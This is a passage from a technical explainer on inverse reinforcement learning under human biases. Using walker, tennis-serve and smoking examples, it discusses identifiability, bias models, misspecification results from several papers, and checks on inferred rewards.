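Anderson and colleagues think that false beliefs explain most of the players' errors. Nadal won about 71 per cent of his service games against Djokovic. They calculate that he could have won nearly 92 per cent by planning one point at a time with accurate beliefs, and that planning for the whole game would have added nothing. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would not have adapted.

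The models use the same numbers to predict serve directions and the results of points, so the estimated beliefs are not pure measures of what players think. Players may also have had information that the records lack, such as how tired they were.

Sometimes an analyst knows only part of the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction. The study assumes that giving up on a story is worth zero, so the rewards for reading on can be measured relative to giving up. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even if the model fits the readers' choices perfectly.

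Known rewards also help to exclude the degenerate planners. If someone offered the walker a prize for arriving early, a planner that ignored rewards would produce the same behaviour as before, and one that minimised reward would make the walker arrive later. The analyst still has to assume that the walker wants the prize, or that tennis players want to win. Behaviour alone can't establish that, so a known reward is a normative assumption, although often a very safe one.

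### New environments and other people

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their reward up to a constant. Suppose an unbiased walker with β = 1 takes the park on 73 per cent of mornings. A learner can always reproduce a policy by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.31 for the park and −1.31 for the road. If the city then removes the park gate, the learner using this reward still predicts the park on 73 per cent of mornings. The walker actually takes it on 88 per cent, so observing the second environment shows that the learned reward is wrong.

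That proof assumes a known model of how the person plans. When the bias is unknown, a new environment can still help distinguish between specific explanations. Once the gate is gone, a false belief about it predicts that the walker will take the park on 88 per cent of mornings, while a dislike of the park predicts 54 per cent. If the walker takes the park on 17 of the next 20 mornings, the odds favour the false belief by about 76 to one. These observations can't distinguish the false belief from the reversed pair, which also predicts 88 per cent.

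Observing other people can also help identify a person's goal if they share that goal but have different biases, as in Yao and colleagues' comparison of people with different planning horizons.

### Asking people what they want

A person's own account of their goals can settle some questions quickly. If the walker says they want to get to work sooner, most observers would discard the idea that they enjoy long journeys. But people can be worse at describing what they should do than at doing it.

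A tennis serve close to the edge of the service box is harder to return but more likely to miss. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to choose the best places to aim their serves. The researchers marked each target on the court with tape and recorded 567 serves. They then calculated where each player should have aimed, given how widely that player's serves scattered.

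In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target area, and first or second serve, the stated target was closer to the edge than the centre of the player's actual serves was. These centres were also usually too close to the edge, but they were much nearer to the calculated optimum than the stated targets were. A learner that relied on the stated targets would have overestimated how much risk the players should take, or wanted to take.

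The gap was largest for second serves, perhaps partly because the players said they would use the same targets for both serves. Some players also heard others choose. If a player consistently missed in one direction, the centre of their serves might differ from where they were aiming.

The players all had the same goal but were mistaken about how to achieve it. This suggests that an analyst should give more weight to what people say about the outcome they want than to what they say about the best way to get it.

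### Reporting every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward function, a learner can report all those that remain possible. Kim and colleagues do this by setting a limit, ε, on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. The learner keeps every reward function r for which

best achievable value under r − value of the person's behaviour under r ≤ ε

It repeats this for each person and keeps only the rewards that pass every test.

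Suppose there are three options, with rewards that can't be negative and must add up to 1. One person always picks A and is never more than 0.1 short of the best option. Another always picks B and is never more than 0.2 short. The remaining rewards include these:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The learner can't tell whether C is the best option or the worst, but an assistant can still choose well by picking A, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best option under every remaining reward. C could be 0.6 worse. Rawat and Rust similarly cite work showing that some, but not all, predictions about new situations are the same under every reward that fits.

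The analyst can use this approach without identifying the bias, but must limit how much reward the bias could lose. A limit that is too low excludes the true rewards. If these were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the second person would fall 0.4 short of the best, which a limit of 0.2 doesn't allow. A higher limit is less likely to exclude the true rewards but leaves more possible reward functions. With no limit, every reward function fits, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof.

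The middle row of the table, where all the options are worth the same, is always among the possibilities because nobody can choose badly under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need an additional rule for picking a useful reward function from the set. Adding people never enlarges the set, and a new person is sure to shrink it if they often do things that nobody else did and have a low enough limit.

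A correct bias model doesn't always reduce the set to one useful answer either, as Skalse and Abate proved for people who discount hyperbolically.

### Choosing between an assumed and a learned bias

An analyst can begin by fitting several plausible explanations and comparing what an assistant would do under each. If they all lead to the same action, it doesn't matter for that decision which one is right, and the analyst can use the simplest.

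A small error in the assumed model may also be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which a person's behavior can differ from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong.

If the explanations lead to different actions, the choice of model depends mainly on what else the analyst has:

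| Evidence | Bias model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known rewards, where the errors match a familiar bias | Assumed, with its strength estimated from those tasks | One or two unknown numbers need little data and allow exact planning |
| Tasks with known rewards, where a familiar bias explains only some of the errors | Mixed: an exact planner with one part learned | The learned part can represent what the formula misses |
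| Thousands of tasks with known rewards, where no familiar bias fits | Learned | A network can represent a bias that nobody has described |
| No known rewards, but good reason to think the person is competent | Mixed: a near-optimal planner, adjusted to fit the behaviour | The starting point helps to exclude reversed goals |
| No known rewards and no evidence of competence | None | The analyst can report the set of possible rewards under a generous limit, or collect more data |

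Shah and colleagues also recommend a middle ground between assuming a bias and learning everything from data. Reddy and colleagues' method for estimating internal dynamics takes this approach: it assumes how people plan and uses data to learn only what they believe.

When two explanations remain and imply different actions, a small intervention may take less effort than building a better model. For example, telling the walker how often the park gate is really open would test the same two explanations as removing the gate.

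## Checking the inferred reward before relying on it

Nobody can compare the inferred reward directly with what the person values, whichever bias model the analyst chooses. The analyst can instead test whether the reward predicts behaviour that the learner hasn't seen, but a wrong reward can pass that test.

### Why good predictions are not enough

As the removal of the park gate showed, a reward can reproduce the observed behaviour exactly and still fail in a new environment. With β = 1, this log-policy reward is

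r̂(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the smoothed maximum of these rewards is ln 1 = 0. Every state therefore has a value of zero, Q equals ln π, and the softmax rule returns exactly the observed policy. Rawat and Rust show how this reward relates to the true one:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − V(s)

The inferred reward now includes the real dynamics, p. For the unbiased walker, the detour gets a reward of zero because someone at a locked gate has only one option. The park's reward instead includes the penalty for the detour, weighted by the old one-in-four chance of finding the gate locked. If the city starts locking the gate on 90 per cent of mornings, a walker who knows this will choose the park on only 17 per cent of mornings. The learner still predicts 73 per cent, and an assistant using its reward would recommend the park.

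Less contrived rewards can also predict behaviour well and be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 per cent of days. A model with the correct goal but a slightly wrong account of the person's planning might mispredict two days, and so appear less accurate. The two models' predictions would differ more clearly if a shortcut to the goal appeared, since the first predicts that the person would carry on with the boring task.

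### How much a small modelling error can matter

No bias model will be exact, and Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any model and any record of behavior, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one.

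In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number from 0 to 1. A parameter θ describes the person's taste, with θ near 0 meaning they like low numbers and θ near 1 meaning they like high ones. Suppose someone with θ near 0 greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers next to 1. If the range is a trillionth wide and the bias makes each number in it a billion times as likely to be chosen, fewer than one choice in 1,000 will fall there. The person's behaviour hardly differs from the model, but if the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the choices that were recorded.

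They also prove a more encouraging result:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · Eₛ[ D_KL( π*(· | s) ‖ π̃(· | s) ) ]

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred reward, π* is the person's policy, and π̃ is the policy that the learner's model predicts under the true reward. The right-hand side averages the gap between the two policies over the states the person visits. If that average gap halves, the upper bound on the expected squared error also halves.

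The bound requires that exactly one reward fits the data best and that the policies are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere, by at least c. An action that has become less likely as a reward rises therefore can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid that breaks this natural-sounding condition. In it, going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

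In the walker example, the bound is informative when the bias is small but not when it is large. Suppose β = 1 and the learner considers rewards for the park from −4 to 0. If the walker thinks the gate is locked on 26 per cent of mornings instead of 25, the learner infers −1.04 instead of −1, and the bound allows an error of about 0.06. If the walker thinks it is locked on 71 per cent of mornings, the belief that reversed the walker's preference, the actual error is 1.85 and the bound allows about 6. That is more than the whole range of rewards, so the bound rules none of them out.

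Hong and colleagues derive similar limits from the size of a bias, but these are much looser. For false beliefs about the dynamics, the gap between the policies is at most

2|A| · Rmax · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and Δ is the largest total error in the believed probabilities for any state and action. In their grids, with five actions and γ = 0.98, this is 25,000 times Rmax times Δ.

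Their experiments suggest that ordinary biases do less harm than these limits allow. Besides the grids, they simulated Lunar Lander pilots who misjudged the power of their thrusters and pilots who had stopped training early. In both cases, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad grew less than proportionally with the gap in behaviour. The pattern was similar when they kept the learner's model fixed and shifted a near-perfect pilot's policy in stages towards the policy trained on ten real players. But every test had only one unknown number in the reward, so different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour.

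### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the kinds of error that do no harm at all. They treat the learner's model, f, and the person's real way of behaving, g, as functions that turn rewards into policies. With unlimited data, a learner watching someone with reward R settles on a reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R)

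The model f is robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R, f would recover an equivalent reward if it were correct, and g never produces a policy that f rules out. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires only that R′ and R have the same best policies, while the stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Learner's model of the person | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
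|---|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | None | None |
| Chooses noisily but expects to choose perfectly later | Any that keep the best action in each state the likeliest | Only a wrong β |
| Chooses noisily and expects to do so later (the soft Bellman equation) | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

The second row shows why some biases seem harmless. The walker who looks only one step ahead still takes the park most often, so the learner recommends the right route even though it infers a reward of 0 for the park instead of −1. This is assured only in the environment where the learner watched the walker. If the city locked the gate on 60 per cent of mornings, the park would be worth −3.4 and the road −3, but the learner would value the park at −2.4 and wrongly recommend it. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models of a person's behaviour can guarantee that the learner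 finds the best policy after every change in the dynamics, even when the model is exactly right.

They also prove that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change the best policies, although they expected nearly correct values to give nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two reward functions by removing the parts that never affect how policies rank, scaling what remains to a length of one, and halving the distance between the results. This measure ranges from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the standard models are not ε-robust for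 any ε below 0.5, which corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the two reward functions.

A small error can have a large effect when big rewards and costs nearly cancel. Suppose a job costs someone 89.5 in effort and pays 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the job is worth a net 0.5 to them. A learner that knows the value of the payment but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers that the effort costs 90.5. If an employer then offers 90 immediately for the same job, the person should accept, but refusing is better according to the learner's estimate. The error in the inferred cost equals the error in the discount factor times the payment, so with a payment of 10,000 the inferred cost would be wrong by 100.

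Rare events cause the same problem when the learner is wrong about what a person believes about the dynamics. If someone thinks an accident has a 2 per cent chance and the learner assumes they think it has a 1 per cent chance, the learner infers that they mind the accident twice as much as they do.

A wrong β is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound on the loss from a wrong β when the person follows the soft Bellman equation. If the true β is k times the assumed one, the inferred reward is k times the true reward, and the bound is proportional to (k − 1)². The bound is therefore 25 times as high for a 50 per cent error as for a 10 per cent error, and more demonstrations don't remove the loss. The loss arises because the paper's measure of a policy's value depends partly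 on how random the policy is. An assistant that always took the best action under the rescaled reward would lose nothing.

The scale does matter if the assistant must weigh the inferred reward against something else. A learner that assumed β = 2 would infer an advantage of 0.5 for the park, half the true value of 1. If the park charged a fee worth 0.7, the learner would then wrongly favour the road.

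### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in those models can ruin the inference. They disagree partly about what counts as a large error in the reward. Suppose the park is better than the road by 0.001. With β = 1, the walker takes the park route on 50.025 per cent of mornings. A slight bias lowers this to 49.975 per cent, and the learner infers that the road is better by 0.001. The squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, is 0.000004. The distance used by Skalse and Abate is 1, the largest possible, because the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders.

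Skalse and Abate object that a measure like Hong and colleagues' can be very small for rewards with opposite rankings and very large for rewards with the same ranking. The criticism is fair, but their own measure ignores how much a wrong choice loses. Here, the walker would lose just 0.001 each morning by following the wrong advice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some new environments would amplify small differences between rewards.

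The two papers also make different assumptions about the possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is rarely true. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, including those with large rewards that nearly cancel out. They point out in their 2023 paper that a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition has a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best. Considering a narrower set of reward functions can therefore remove the worst cases, but it only helps if the set includes the true one.

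An analyst cannot tell from either result whether a particular application is safe. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. The checks below test for such failures directly, starting with the one that needs no new data.

### Recovering known rewards from simulated people

The analyst chooses some plausible rewards, simulates people with those rewards and each suspected bias, and gives the learner about as much simulated behaviour as the real record contains. Some of the simulated people should have no bias. If the learner can't recover their rewards either, the problem is in the data or the algorithm.

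The next table shows the results for a learner that assumes the walker knows how often the gate is locked. The true reward for the park is −1, and the park is the better route in both environments.

| How often the walker thinks the gate is locked | Inferred reward for the park | Advice if the gate is locked on 25% of mornings | Advice if it is locked on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1 | Park | Park |
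| 40% | −1.6 | Park | Road |
| 60% | −2.4 | Road | Road |

An analyst who tested only in the original environment would mistake the second row for a success. The analyst should also check how often the learner's 95 per cent intervals contain the true reward, because overconfidence is a failure too.

A learner that passes can cope with the biases and rewards that the analyst simulated, but real people may have others. The analyst can make the test more realistic by training a policy to imitate real people on a task with a known goal, as Hong and colleagues did, and using that policy in place of a formula.

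### Predicting behaviour in a changed environment

Next, the analyst writes down what each candidate reward predicts people will do after a change to the real environment, then makes the change. The log-policy reward is a useful baseline because it always predicts that people will behave as before. If an inferred reward predicts no better than this baseline, there is no evidence that it captures anything beyond the old behaviour.

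Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot by two methods and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely with the method that mixes the training dynamics into the reward, but learned to crawl with a method designed to separate them.

The change has to affect something the old data left uncertain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* automates the choice of change. Its learner first observes people in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. The method assumes that people are unbiased apart from noise, so an analyst who suspects a bias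 should also look for changes for which the rival explanations predict different behavior.

A prediction can fail even when the inferred reward is right. The walker may not have noticed that the gate is gone, or may need a few weeks to change a habit. Checking what the walker knows and continuing to watch can help distinguish these possibilities.

Good predictions don't prove that the reward is right either. Steinhardt and Evans extend the smoker example to Bob, who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behavior correctly here too, but an assistant that relied on it might offer him cigarettes.

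### Comparing the advice from rival models

The analyst can also refit the same data under each plausible bias model and compare which actions would be best under each inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans simulate this for someone who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last day. They infer the reward for finishing with two models, one that allows only random errors and one that also allows hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first model gives a very high probability that finishing isn't worth the effort, but under the second this probability never becomes high. An assistant using the first model might suggest giving up when the person could use help getting started.

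When the person finally does the work on day nine, the first model attributes the whole record to a lot of noise, and its reward estimate returns roughly to its starting value. An analyst who looked only at the final estimate would miss how wrong the model was three days earlier, so it helps to compare the models at each point where an assistant would have to act.

For the walker who usually takes the road, the two main explanations give these values:

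| Explanation | Road | Park, gate as now | Park, gate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the gate | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Dislike of the park | −3 | −3.85 | −2.85 |

With the gate in place, the two explanations lead to different advice, and acting on the wrong one means a loss of about 1 either way, so the reward fails the check for this decision. If the city removes the gate, both explanations favour the park, so the reward passes.

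The analyst should also vary the discount factor and the dynamics, because a small error in either can matter a lot. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future cover a fairly wide range. If the advice changes across that range, the assistant shouldn't rely on it.

Agreement between the models is reassuring only if one of them is roughly right. They may all share a mistake, such as including an action that the person can't take. If the walker commutes by bicycle and the park bans bicycles, both explanations in the table, a dislike of the park and a false belief about the gate, may be wrong.

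### Asking the person

An analyst can check an inferred reward function by asking people about the trade-offs it implies, since people can't judge it from a list of numbers. If the inferred reward for the park is −2.85, the analyst can ask whether the walker would take a 25-minute route along the road to avoid ten minutes in the park if there were no gate. If the answer is no, the inferred reward is probably wrong, and the analyst can ask about the gate.

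The question "Do you like the park route?" could get a no from someone who likes the park but thinks the gate is usually locked. It is better to give people the relevant facts first and, as the tennis players' stated targets suggest, to ask about outcomes rather than methods.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss the idea that people's choices reflect their values better when they have had time to think, consult experts or try out the options. Bob's considered answer about whether he wants help to quit smoking may be better evidence of his values than years of cigarette purchases. They add that turning this idea into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult.

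Even if people agree with a description of the inferred reward after careful thought, the reward may still be wrong. They may agree because the description sounds reasonable, or because it matches what they think they ought to want. They may also hold the same false belief when they answer as when they act. Their answers are most useful when they conflict with the inferred reward, because the analyst then knows which trade-off to investigate.

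A reward that passes all four checks could still be wrong in an untested situation. Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. For the walker, that might mean an assistant that suggests the park but asks again if the walker keeps taking the road.
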